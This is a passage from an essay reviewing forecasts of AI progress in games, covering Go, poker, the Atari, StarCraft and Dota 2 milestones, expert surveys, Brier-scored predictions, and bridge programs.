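| Crazy Stone | 32 | None | 1929 |
| AlphaGo, rollouts only | 48 | None | 1457 |
| AlphaGo, policy network and rollouts | 48 | 8 | 2416 |
| AlphaGo, complete | 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| AlphaGo, complete | 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| AlphaGo, complete | 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

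The tests of different numbers of processors allowed two seconds a move instead of five, so comparisons across the table are approximate.

The large cluster mattered less than Brundage suggested. The Fan Hui version used about 25 times as many CPUs and 22 times as many GPUs as the single-machine version, but was only 250 points stronger, which is about one rank and a fifth of its lead over Crazy Stone. Brundage also pointed out that hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2200 to well over 3000. More than half of that gain came from adding a second GPU, which doesn't require a large company's resources.

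Even with the same number of CPUs, Crazy Stone would have been weaker than the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui. Grace found that doubling computing power added roughly 100 points to a Go program of that era, with smaller gains at higher levels. The Fan Hui version had 38 times as many CPUs as Crazy Stone, or a little over five doublings. Even at a full 100 points each, these doublings would have raised Crazy Stone to only about 2450, almost 700 points below the Fan Hui version.

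However, the rest of the gap did not necessarily come from better ideas alone. AlphaGo's networks were too slow to be useful without GPUs, and Crazy Stone could not use them. Training also took a great deal of computing, which is not included in a count of the processors used during a game. DeepMind used 50 GPUs for about three weeks to train the first network on human games, then for another day of self-play and a week of training the value network.

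The version of AlphaGo with a policy network and rollouts but no value network gives some idea of what rivals could have achieved, because Darkforest also combined a network that predicted moves with Monte Carlo search. It was two ranks above Crazy Stone, about half the lead of the complete program on one machine. Adding the value network gained another two ranks. However, the gain from each part depends on the others. A version with the value network and rollouts but no policy network had an Elo rating of only 2077, less than one rank above Crazy Stone.

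The human games were useful but not essential in the long run, since DeepMind later trained AlphaGo Zero without any. The effect of a larger team is harder to estimate because nobody can rerun the project with two people. Forecasters also could not have inferred from a trend in programs written by individuals that a company would hire a team to work on Go.

Zen's results in 2016 suggest that progress also sped up outside DeepMind. Zen beat one professional with a four-stone handicap in February, another with three stones in March and a third with two in July. Later that year it won one of three even games against Cho Chikun, a 9-dan professional, on a machine with 44 processor cores and four GPUs. It had gained about four stones in a year, while programs had gained at most about one stone in the previous three and a half years.

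This supports Brundage's view that neural networks were about to change computer Go with or without AlphaGo. But it isn't independent evidence, because Zen's programmers could read DeepMind's paper from January 2016 onward. They also had a corporate sponsor by then. Zen's 7-dan rank that January is better evidence of what it could do without DeepMind's help, and that rank was only one above the 2012 level.

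The most informative test would have been AlphaGo against Darkforest or the newest Zen on the same computer, but nobody published such a match. The tournament in the Nature paper included an older version of Zen but not Darkforest, which went offline after the AlphaGo announcement. DeepMind never released AlphaGo for others to test. So we know AlphaGo on a single machine was about four ranks stronger than the established programs, but not how far ahead it was of the neural-network programs replacing them.

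## Poker forecasts before Libratus and Pluribus

Forecasters could extrapolate from the ranks of Go programs, but they had no such record for poker in the 1990s because hardly anyone was working on poker programs. In *Computer Poker*, a 1995 survey from the University of Alberta, Billings found very little academic research on the game.

Two years later the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer wrote that researchers were "nowhere close" to solving full-scale poker, and that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so." Pena (1999), in *Koller and Pfeffer's work*, quotes the passage and their reason, the size of the game. The game tree for five-card draw, with one node for each possible state, has more than 10^25 nodes. The largest poker games Koller and Pfeffer had solved had about 140,000 nodes, according to Gilpin and Sandholm (2007), in *Better Automated Abstraction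 Techniques for Imperfect Information Games*.

### What solving means

Solving a two-player poker game means finding an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Each strategy gives a probability for every action in every situation, such as betting a certain weak hand one time in five. Someone who plays an equilibrium strategy and alternates seats cannot lose on average, even if the opponent knows the strategy. A program can beat professionals without coming close to an equilibrium, because the professionals may never find its weaknesses.

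Older methods listed every complete plan a player might follow. Koller and Pfeffer's 1995 paper *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games* showed how quickly such lists grow. In a simplified poker game with eight cards, their formulas give 6,561 plans for one player and 65,536 for the other, although the game tree has only about 500 nodes. Koller and two colleagues had found a way to describe a strategy by the sequences of moves a player can make, of which this game has only 33 per player. Linear programming, a standard method of optimizing many quantities at once, could then find the equilibrium. With this approach, the amount of computation grew roughly in line with the size of the tree, but the tree for real poker was still far too big.

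### Shrinking the game

The 1995 paper also suggested a way around the problem. Players in small poker games often treated different hands alike, so a program could group similar deals and solve the resulting smaller game, a method researchers call abstraction.

A team at Alberta did this for two-player limit hold'em in 2003. Billings, Burch and colleagues, in *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker*, describe three main simplifications:

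- They sorted hands into six or seven groups, usually by strength, with one group for weak hands that might improve.
- They allowed three bets per player in each round instead of four.
- They split the game into overlapping models, each covering at most three of the four betting rounds.

Together these reduced a game of about 10^18 states to models of about 10^7 states. Linear programming solved the models in less than a day.

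The solution was exact only for the simplified game and was not guaranteed to work in the real one, so the team tested it against Gautam Rao, one of the best players of short-handed limit hold'em. Rao finished ahead after about 7,000 hands, but the lead was too small to be statistically conclusive.

Finer groupings soon ran into the limits of linear programming. By 2007 Gilpin and Sandholm needed six days and 70 gigabytes of memory to solve a model of the first three betting rounds.

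### Learning from regret

Counterfactual regret minimization, introduced in 2007, avoids the huge linear program. The computer repeatedly plays both sides of the game. At each decision, it adds up how much better each action would have done than the strategy it was using, then chooses actions in proportion to these regrets.

In a simplified poker game, one player always holds a queen, and the other holds a king or a jack with equal probability. Each player puts one chip in the pot. The second player always bets another chip with the king and may bluff with the jack. If the second player bets, the first can fold and lose one chip, or call and win two chips against a jack or lose two against a king.

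1. Suppose the queen folds every time while the opponent bluffs with every jack. Calling would have broken even instead of losing one chip, so the regret for not calling is 1.
2. Suppose the queen then calls every time while the opponent never bluffs. Each call loses one chip more than folding would have. But the opponent now bets only half the time, so the regret for not folding is 1 × ½ = 0.5.
3. The regrets are now 1 for calling and 0.5 for folding, so in the next round the queen calls two times in three.

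The opponent adjusts its bluffing in the same way. Over many rounds, the average strategies approach an equilibrium in which the opponent bluffs one time in three with a jack, and a player with a queen calls two bets in three. The calling rate reached that figure early in this example only by coincidence. At equilibrium, the opponent has a king for three bets in four, so calling with a queen loses one chip on average, the same as folding.

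The memory this method needs grows in proportion to the number of distinct situations a player can face, rather than with the square of that number, as in efficient linear programming. Researchers could therefore solve much larger games, with up to 38 billion situations by 2012.

### The 2015 solution

In January 2015 Michael Bowling's group at Alberta announced that it had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the announcement, reports that the game has 3.16 × 10^17 states. Removing symmetries, such as swapping one suit for another, left about 14 trillion decision points. The group ran a faster version of regret minimization on 200 computers for 68.5 days, without grouping different hands together.

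The resulting program, Cepheus, would lose at most 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, on average, to a perfect opponent. Bowling and colleagues chose their threshold by imagining somebody who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That is about 61 million hands. The standard deviation of one hand is about five big blinds, so after that many hands, luck could still hide an average loss of

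1.64 × 5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand.

A lifetime of play would therefore not reliably distinguish Cepheus from an exact solution.

Whether the 2015 result met Koller and Pfeffer's standard depends on what "full-scale poker" includes. Bowling and colleagues count two-player limit hold'em, which people play for high stakes. But Koller and Pfeffer's own example, five-card draw, is at least 30 million times larger, and in 1995 they had written of solving poker "completely", which an approximation does not quite do. Their judgment was wrong about a real form of poker, but the 2015 result does not show that it was wrong about five-card draw. If "unlikely" meant a 10 percent chance and limit hold'em counts as full-scale poker, the Brier score is 0.81.

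Koller and Pfeffer's pessimism would have been justified if computers had improved but algorithms had not. If the largest solvable game had doubled in size every 18 months from 1997, it would have reached about 450 million nodes by 2015. Two-player limit hold'em is about 700 million times larger than that. They had good reason to think their own method would never be enough, but by writing "ever" they also ruled out methods that nobody had invented yet.

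### Polaris at limit hold'em

Programs beat professionals at limit hold'em well before Cepheus, though Alberta's Polaris narrowly lost its July 2007 match against Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. A side had to finish at least 25 small bets ahead to win one of the four sessions. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computers master the game board* explains that the team used three versions of the program, and McManus (2008), in *LH and AI*, gives the scores:

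| Session | Version of Polaris | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Careful | Draw |
| 2 | Aggressive | Polaris won by 95 small bets |
| 3 | Learning during play | Humans won by 82 |
| 4 | Careful | Humans won by 57 |

The humans finished 37 small bets ahead, or less than a hundredth of a bet per hand. This total takes into account the seven-bet lead that the university recorded for Polaris in the drawn session.

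An improved Polaris played a team of online professionals in July 2008. It won three matches, lost two and drew one, finishing $195,000 ahead at stakes where a small bet was $1,000. Over roughly 6,000 hands, that is about 0.03 small bets per hand. Polaris won overall, but the result is weak evidence that it was the stronger player. Bowling and colleagues estimated that even 100,000 hands without duplicate dealing would leave an uncertainty of 0.03 small bets per hand either way.

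Later analysis found that the 2008 version was far from a solution, since a perfect counter-strategy would have beaten it by 235 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Cepheus, which is not designed to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, beat it by only 22 thousandths.

### Libratus at no-limit

No-limit players can bet any amount up to all their chips, which makes the game tree vastly larger than in limit poker. In 2008 McManus reported a widespread assumption that Polaris would have "almost no chance" against top professionals at no-limit.

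Libratus worked out an overall strategy beforehand, then used a supercomputer to calculate a more precise one for the later part of each hand as it was played, so it did not need to solve the whole game. Each night it also repaired the three most important weaknesses the professionals had found that day, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The professionals responded by betting more aggressively early in the hand, probably to avoid the late rounds where Libratus was strongest.

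Libratus won 1,766,250 chips over 120,000 hands in January 2017, or 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Less than two years earlier, professionals had beaten Claudico by 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands.

### The forecasts

Poker researchers published few dated forecasts. Neither Billings nor Tuomas Sandholm, who led the Libratus project, seems to have given one before these wins. Bowling predicted superhuman Go within five years but apparently gave no date for poker. In 2008 he told the University of Alberta only that computers could play "perfectly" given enough computing power.

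His colleague Jonathan Schaeffer came closer to giving a date. In *Playing Your Cards Right* (Peterson, 1998), he said he "would love to say" his program would face some of the world's best players within a year, but "that remains to be seen." Before the 2007 match, he told *Scientific American* that humans were probably better and that the match would likely show it.

Laak was more impressed by Polaris than its makers were. During the 2007 match he told the University of Alberta that he would bet on the program against any human. He thought two-player limit poker was about 10 percent "solved" and that the rest would be solved in the next few years.

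The clearest deadline came from the Associated Press (2007), which wrote that computers were expected to surpass the best human poker players "within a decade" but did not name anyone who expected this.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle Brunson, professional player | 1979 | No computer could ever profit from psychology against a full table | Pluribus won at full tables in 2019, but without using psychology |
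| Jonathan Schaeffer | 1998 | Hoped to face top players in a year | Took about five years |
| Jonathan Schaeffer | July 2007 | Humans likely to win that month's match | Correct |
| Phil Laak | July 2007 | Two-player limit solved in a few years | Took 7½ years |
| Associated Press | July 2007 | Better than the best humans within a decade | Correct for two players; two years too early for six |
| Ian Ayres, author | November 2007 | Humans may soon have no chance online | Too vague to score |

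Brunson's and Ayres's forecasts both appear in McManus. If Laak's "few years" meant three or four, the wait he predicted was between 0.4 and 0.5 times the actual wait, which makes his forecast about as good as John McCarthy's in the Levy bet.

Researchers made firmer predictions about method. *Poker as a Testbed for Machine Intelligence Research* (Billings, Papp and colleagues, 1998) called opponent modeling, or learning how a particular opponent plays, "essential to success." The Alberta team still wrote in 2003 that a program would "almost certainly" need it to surpass all humans. Rao agreed, telling the team that their program would "kill everyone" once they added it. Koller had disagreed in 1998, pointing out that chess programs did very well without it.

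Koller had been too pessimistic about solving poker but understood better than the Alberta team what a winning program would need. Libratus used the professionals' play to find and repair its own weaknesses rather than to try to exploit their mistakes.

### Six players

Theory gave good reasons to expect six-player poker to take much longer, although nobody seems to have published a date for that either. With two players, whatever one loses the other wins, so an opponent's mistakes cannot hurt someone who plays an equilibrium strategy. With three, one opponent's bad call can cost the equilibrium player money and benefit the third player. Also, if the players follow different equilibria, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium. Even a program that calculated an equilibrium perfectly would therefore not be guaranteed to break even.

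The Alberta team had recognized some of these difficulties in 2003, when it called games with more than two players a "challenging extension" and planned to work on them next. In *Poker*, Kendall and Schaeffer also listed multiple players among the features that made poker a richer test for AI than chess or Go.

Pluribus beat professionals in July 2019, two and a half years after Libratus. Its creators, Noam Brown and Sandholm, trained it by a form of regret minimization against copies of itself. The method's theoretical guarantee no longer applied, and they did not try to prove that Pluribus played an equilibrium, but it played well. During a hand, it searched only part of the way ahead and considered several ways its opponents might play from there. Libratus had calculated to the end of the hand, which would have taken far too long with six players. Training took eight days on a single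 64-core server.

In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. After a statistical adjustment to remove much of the luck, it won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was winning, and the result was significant at the 5 percent level. It would have narrowly missed that level on a two-sided test, which requires a lead of 1.96 standard errors, because Pluribus's lead was 1.92. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. Luck is unlikely to explain both results together.

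The theoretical objections were correct, but they concerned guarantees, and a program can beat professionals without one. Brown and Sandholm could also reuse much of what they had learned from Libratus, so their win with Pluribus followed much sooner than it would have for a team starting from nothing.

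## Surveys and probability forecasts for Atari, StarCraft and Dota 2

The closest thing to a published forecast date for multiplayer poker came from a survey. In May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Katja Grace and four colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Eight of these involved games, including playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker.

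### The 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 percent) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, to avoid drawing more replies from people with strong views on it. Respondents had similar backgrounds to non-respondents but had spent less time in the field, an average of 8.6 years compared with 11.1.

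Each respondent saw only a random selection of the milestones, so the median for each game milestone is based on 24 to 44 answers, with the fewest for StarCraft. With a random sample of 24, the margin of error for the median covers roughly the middle half of the answers.

Some respondents gave the years by which a milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible by certain fixed years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50 percent. Alexander uses different medians, apparently taken more directly from the answers. For Go with limited training, the two methods give dates about ten years apart.

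The table shows both sets of dates, the medians from the 2022 repeat of the survey, and Alexander's account of the milestones that programs had reached by 2023.

| Milestone | 2016, fitted curves | 2016, Alexander | 2022, Alexander | Status in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players on new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | Unmet |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | 2019 | 2027 | Met in 2019 |
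| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | 2020 | 2025 | Unmet |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of training | 2023 | 2021 | 2027 | Unmet |
| Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Unmet |
| Explain a program's moves to a layman, in any game it plays well | 2026 | 2026 | 2031 | Met in 2022 |
| Play a random computer game like a novice after ten minutes | 2028 | 2026 | 2032 | Unmet |
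| Beat the best Go players with as few training games as they had played | 2034 | Mid-2024 | 2032 | Unmet |

The poker forecast was accurate. The fitted median was 3.6 years, and Pluribus beat professionals in July 2019, about 3.1 years after the survey. The ratio of predicted to actual wait was 1.2.

The worst miss was Angry Birds, in which players knock down towers with a catapult. Respondents expected it to be the first milestone reached, but by 2023 it was the only one of the 32 still unmet after a date by which they had been 90 percent confident of success.

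But a milestone may be unmet only because nobody had tried hard enough. The surveys asked when a task would be feasible, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define as the point at which one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. DeepMind put a large team on AlphaGo, whereas the survey's description of the Angry Birds milestone mentions only a competition at an academic conference. A large laboratory might have been able to win at Angry Birds years earlier. If so, the respondents were right about feasibility, and the forecast should not be counted as a miss in the table.

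### Milestones that are hard to judge

The full wording of the StarCraft item, in AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting*, requires a program to beat the best players "given a video of the screen." AlphaStar received a list of units and their properties instead, so Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, treated the forecast as unresolved. Korzekwa did not know how hard it would be to make a program work from video, but had the impression from people with more expertise that it was not out of reach. Korzekwa gives the survey's median date as 2021, so there are three published medians for this question.

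There is a better case that programs reached one of the Atari milestones early. In March 2020 DeepMind announced Agent57, which outscored the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari test set. The blog post *Atari early* argues that the milestone about all Atari games was more likely than not feasible by then, although the median survey respondent had given it a 10 percent chance by 2021. If so, the milestone became feasible about 3.9 years after the survey, whereas the fitted median forecast was 8.8 years, 2.3 times as long.

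Alexander's table lists this milestone as unmet in 2023. It describes the opponents as "the best human Atari players", but the survey question specified professional game testers, who are much easier to beat. It is still doubtful whether the "all Atari games" condition was met, because Atari released far more than 57. Even so, the survey's wording makes the case for an early date stronger than Alexander's table suggests.

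The milestone about explaining moves may not have been met, though judges accepted that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had met it in late 2022. The milestone requires an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman", so a fluent but false account of why a chess program chose its moves might pass.

A researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities scored the 2016 survey's milestone forecasts in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. The experts' Brier score was 0.19 at first, then rose to 0.21 when the researcher changed two disputed rulings on game milestones, one about StarCraft and one about explaining moves. Both scores are better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 percent, but the two changes cut the experts' advantage by a third.

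### The later surveys

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports that in a survey in late 2019, forecasts for several near-term milestones had moved earlier since 2016. But when Grace's team put the original questions to a new group of about 740 researchers in 2022, the forecast dates for all eight game items moved later.

The predicted dates for the eight items moved later by an average of 5.3 years between 2016 and 2022, so the average predicted wait fell only from 6.8 years to 6.1. Alexander suggests that respondents choose a wait that sounds right for a hard but possible task, and would choose much the same wait whenever anyone asked.

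This criticism is unfair to some answers. Anyone who had expected a StarCraft win in 2020 had to give a later date when asked in 2022, because it hadn't happened. The poker answer is harder to defend, because respondents did not expect a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, eight years after Pluribus beat five professionals at a time. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something a program could already do, or thought that beating five professionals was not the same as being able to win a large tournament.

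The question about explaining moves tests the first of these excuses, since no program had met that milestone when the survey closed. Respondents expected it to take nine years, and ChatGPT came out three months later. If the judges were right to accept ChatGPT, the predicted wait was 36 times the actual one, which is a large error even though short waits inflate the ratio.

The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents and around 250 answers per task. Grace and colleagues report that the expected dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. They kept every task from 2016, including those that programs had already done. Respondents expected all of the game tasks to take ten years or less.

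### Brundage's forecasts for 2017

In January 2017 Miles Brundage, the AI policy researcher who had defended the trend in Go ranks, published a set of forecasts with a probability for each. He scored them a year later in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). This was unusual, because most forecasters in this history gave no probabilities and few checked their results.

The most precise forecasts concerned Atari games, which DeepMind had made a standard test of learning programs. Researchers put the games on a common scale:

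score = 100 × (program − random play) / (human tester − random play)

If random play earns 200 points, the tester 1,200 and the program 4,200, the program scores 400 percent. Researchers train a separate copy of one learning system on each of about 50 games, then report the median of these percentages. They also report the mean, but a few very high scores can dominate it.

Brundage had first tried extrapolating in the spring of 2016. He drew a straight line and an exponential curve through past medians, and predicted that the best median would be around 190 to 250 percent by the end of the year. One new DeepMind system scored near the bottom of that range and another near the top. For the end of 2017, he gave an 80 percent chance that the best median would be between 300 and 500 percent, and a 60 percent chance that it would be between 400 and 500. A system called Ape-X reached 434 percent,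 so both forecasts came true. He also gave a 60 percent chance that the best mean would be between 1,500 and 4,000 percent, and it was.

Brundage did worse with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a maze of rooms and must do many things right before earning any points. He gave a 70 percent chance that a program would score over 120 percent on it by the end of 2017. In 2016 a single run of one system had scored well above that, but its designers could not reliably repeat it, and nobody else managed it in 2017. OpenAI did so in October 2018, ten months late.

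| Forecast for 2017 | Probability | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Atari median between 300 and 500 percent | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| Best Atari median between 400 and 500 percent | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Best Atari mean between 1,500 and 4,000 percent | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| A program matches an earlier Atari system with 5 percent of the data | 70% | True | 0.09 |
| Over 120 percent on Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False | 0.49 |
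| Over 120 percent on Labyrinth, a set of 3D tasks | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Deep learning in one of the top three StarCraft tournament programs | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| No human beats AlphaGo in a five-game match | 90% | True | 0.01 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | True | 0.0025 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| Impressive results in transferring skills between tasks | 70% | False | 0.49 |

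Brundage reported a Brier score of 0.22, which he called better than chance, "but barely." His calculation has 12 terms, but only the 11 forecasts in the table count under his rules. The twelfth appears to be a follow-up to the forecast about transferring skills, and he had said he would leave the follow-up out. Without it the score is 0.21.

He concluded that he had done best in areas he knew well and where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse when he relied on a few optimistic experts, as with Montezuma's Revenge and speech recognition, or on the amount of excitement about a topic. The scores support this. The three forecasts of Atari averages have a mean squared error of 0.12, and the other eight have one of 0.25, no better than saying 50 percent every time.

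Three successes are thin evidence, however, and these three were not independent. Ape-X's 434 percent settled both forecasts of the median at once.

Ape-X also used far more computing power and game experience than earlier systems. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher who helped Brundage judge the results, thought comparing such scores was "more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers" than progress in technology. The best median from a system with resources like those of 2016 was 223 percent, well short of 300. Bellemare judged that all three forecasts of Atari averages would have failed if computing power had been held equal. Counting them as failures would raise the Brier score for the 11 forecasts from 0.21 to 0.30, which is worse than always forecasting 50 percent.

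Brundage was still right to count the forecasts as true, because he had put no limit on computing. The trend he extended included growth in researchers' resources, just as David Levy's trend line for chess ratings included faster machines. The caveat about computing matters if someone uses the forecasts to show that the learning methods themselves were improving at a predictable rate.

All of Brundage's errors came from expecting too much progress, partly because of how he worded the forecasts. Several had only a minimum, such as "over 120 percent", so they could be wrong only if progress was too slow.

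### StarCraft and a result kept secret

One of Brundage's forecasts was still open when he wrote his review. He had given a 50 percent chance that a program would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018, and had turned this into a bet with a Twitter user called ArtirKel.

DeepMind announced its StarCraft project in November 2016. Oriol Vinyals, who led it, said in March 2018 that he did not know whether the program would be able to beat the best players. On November 3, 2018, somebody at a convention asked whether they could play it that day, and he answered that it was "still a bit early in the research."

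Less than six weeks later, on December 12, AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch 5–0. It beat Grzegorz Komincz by the same score on December 19. DeepMind kept both results secret until January 24, 2019. Korzekwa gives these dates, and Synced (2019) gives the same dates for the two matches.

The match took place before Brundage's deadline, but the public learned of it 24 days after the deadline. DeepMind had also kept the Fan Hui result quiet at first. Brundage won if the bet depended on when the match took place, but lost if it depended on what anyone could verify on December 31. There seems to be no published account of how the two settled it.

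His terms had another gap, because he had admitted that he did not know how best to define such a match. Wünsch played AlphaStar with a StarCraft race he did not normally use, and Synced reports that he rated his own skill with it as "not pro level." Komincz played his usual race, so the second match is the safer one to count. The dispute does not affect Brundage's forecasting record, because a forecast of 50 percent scores the same whether or not the event happens.

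People who followed the subject were only mildly surprised by AlphaStar. When Korzekwa surveyed friends, colleagues at AI Impacts and members of a Facebook group in January and February 2019, they said it had arrived, on average, less than a year before they expected it. But they were recalling their expectations after the announcement, and Korzekwa warns that the questions were not worded carefully enough to support firm conclusions.

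Most of the group also expected that within two years, by early 2021, a program without AlphaStar's advantages in how it saw and controlled the game would beat the best players. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster under tighter limits in October 2019, but in 2023 Alexander still counted the survey's StarCraft milestone as unmet.

Experts disagreed about how much even the Grandmaster result meant. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that he had not expected AI to be "essentially" superhuman at StarCraft for perhaps another couple of years. David Churchill, who organizes a tournament for StarCraft programs, told Smithsonian Magazine that AlphaStar had beaten the equivalent of "benchwarmers in the NBA." That description fits the announced matches against Wünsch and Komincz, but in November 2019 AlphaStar also beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, at BlizzCon,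 a fan convention. Those games were too informal to establish which player was stronger, but they are evidence against Churchill's comparison.

### OpenAI's target for Dota 2

In August 2017, an OpenAI program beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former Dota 2 world champion, in a one-on-one version of the game. In June 2018, the company introduced OpenAI Five, which played the team game, and said it aimed to beat a team of top professionals at the world championship event that August, but warned that it might not succeed.

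The results of both companies' main matches were as follows:

| Date | Program | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 11, 2017 | OpenAI's one-on-one program | Danil Ishutin | Won 2–0 |
| August 5, 2018 | OpenAI Five | Team of commentators and current or former professionals | Won 2–1 |
| August 22, 2018 | OpenAI Five | paiN Gaming, a professional team | Lost |
| August 23, 2018 | OpenAI Five | Team of Chinese veterans | Lost |
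| December 12, 2018 | AlphaStar | Dario Wünsch | Won 5–0 |
| December 19, 2018 | AlphaStar | Grzegorz Komincz | Won 5–0 |
| January 24, 2019 | AlphaStar, with a camera view | Grzegorz Komincz | Lost 0–1 |
| April 13, 2019 | OpenAI Five | OG, the reigning world champions | Won 2–0 |

OpenAI missed its deadline by less than eight months, but that was a large share of the total wait. The company had allowed about two months and needed more than nine and a half. The ratio of allowed to actual time was 0.2, slightly worse than Herbert Simon's 0.25 for chess. The comparison is harsh on OpenAI, because it had announced a goal rather than a prediction, and delays of a few months are common in engineering projects.

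OpenAI attributed the program's improvement between its 2018 losses and its win over OG mainly to training with eight times as much computing power. An outsider could not have predicted the date of the win from past results alone, because the date depended on how much OpenAI decided to spend.

### Musk's League of Legends challenge

On November 25, 2025, Elon Musk challenged the top League of Legends team to a 2026 match against Grok 5, a language model that his company xAI had not yet released. He wrote, "Let's see if @Grok5 can beat the best human team" (Ngo 2025, *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*). League of Legends, like Dota 2, is played by two teams of five.

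Musk's conditions for Grok 5 were stricter than those for OpenAI Five. According to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025), Grok would have to watch the screen through a camera and react and click no faster than an average human. It would also have to learn the game by reading and experimenting. OpenAI Five was built for one game and received its information directly from the software.

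T1, which had just won its third world championship in a row, replied "We are ready, R U?", as reported in lolnow.gg's *Elon Musk wants Grok 5 to play against the “best human team”* (2025). Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the company that makes the game, also expressed interest, according to Coleman's *The Worst News You've Ever Heard*. But nobody had set a date or agreed on terms.

No match appears to have taken place by early December 2026. xAI's newest model in September was Grok 4.7. *Forget GTA 6 (ahem)* (Allan, 2026) describes it producing a simple video game from a single prompt. In November, Musk was still predicting what Grok 5 would achieve in the following two or three months, according to the International Business Times UK.

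Musk committed himself to very little with "Let's see if". He gave no probability and staked no money, and he can say the challenge was never a forecast. If the year ends without a match, nobody will know whether Grok could have won. David Levy and John McCarthy avoided this problem in 1968 by agreeing that Levy would win their bet if no program had beaten him by the deadline.

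## Forecasts for bridge, Stratego and Diplomacy

Around 1990 Zia Mahmood, one of the world's best bridge players, offered £1 million of his own money to anyone who produced a computer program that beat him. *Can computers play bridge?* (Wignall, 1989), a New Zealand newspaper column, mentioned the offer in May 1989, but later writers date it to 1990 or 1992. They also disagree about the terms. According to Tech Monitor, the program had to beat Mahmood and his partner, while The Spectator Australia's *Bridge* (2017) describes a bet that computers could never beat any team Mahmood chose.

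The money looked safe, because the best programs could barely match an average club player. Bob Hamman, who had won the world team championship seven times, said in 1994 that the programs "would have to improve to be hopeless." Wignall, however, thought Mahmood might find the bet harder to win than he expected, though he doubted that the match would ever take place. Derek Rimington, a bridge expert and programmer, had tried a computer on a few deals from a televised game that Mahmood had just won. On one of them, Mahmood bid to take 12 tricks with spades as trumps and failed, but the computer chose diamonds, which would have succeeded.

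It never did, because Mahmood withdrew the offer. The usual explanation is that the progress of a program called GIB impressed him in 1998, but The Spectator Australia says he withdrew the offer after four years, which would be before GIB existed.

The offer and its withdrawal are both weak evidence of what Mahmood expected. Challengers did not have to stake anything, and he would lose money only if a program won. If he put the chance of that at 1 percent, the expected cost was £10,000, which the publicity may have been worth. At 5 percent it was £50,000. He could reasonably have withdrawn the offer while still thinking he would almost certainly win.

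### GIB and the forecasts of 1997 and 1998

Matthew Ginsberg of the University of Oregon wrote GIB. Earlier programs were designed to recognize the standard techniques human players use. GIB deals the hidden cards at random about 50 times, keeping layouts that fit the bidding and play so far. For each layout, it works out the result of playing each possible card if all four players could see all the hands. It then plays the card with the best average result.

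This worked well for playing the cards. In *GIB* (2001), Ginsberg reports that GIB solved 100 of 180 problems from a commercial teaching program, while a leading rival solved 33. A later version of GIB solved 163. At the 1998 world championships in Lille, GIB entered a contest of 12 very difficult card-play problems against about 35 of the world's best players. It led at the halfway mark and finished 12th.

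That summer GIB had also played 14 deals against Mahmood and Michael Rosenberg, who went on to win the Lille contest. It lost by only 6.4 international match points (IMPs), which measure how much better one side does than another with the same cards, on a scale that limits the effect of any single deal.

Fourteen deals are far too few to measure strength at bridge. Ginsberg gives the standard deviation for one deal as about 5.5 IMPs, so for 14 deals it is 5.5 × √14, or about 21. He puts the best players in the world about 2 IMPs a deal ahead of average club players, or 28 over the match. An average club pair would therefore have lost by 6.4 IMPs or less about 15 percent of the time. Ginsberg thought GIB had been luckier than its opponents.

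The forecasts from these years were still optimistic. Chip Martel, a computer scientist and world champion bridge player, said in 1997 that he expected GIB to be the best player in the world by about 2003. Four years later Ginsberg wrote that the work was "roughly on schedule." He had told Peterson in 1997 that GIB was the first expert-level bridge program. Robson, who finished eighth at Lille, reported in *Last chance* (1998) Ginsberg's claim that the contest was the human race's last chance to beat a computer. Alvin Levy was more careful, writing in *The Baron Barclay/OKbridge World Computer Bridge Championships II* that expert play "may still be a few years off."

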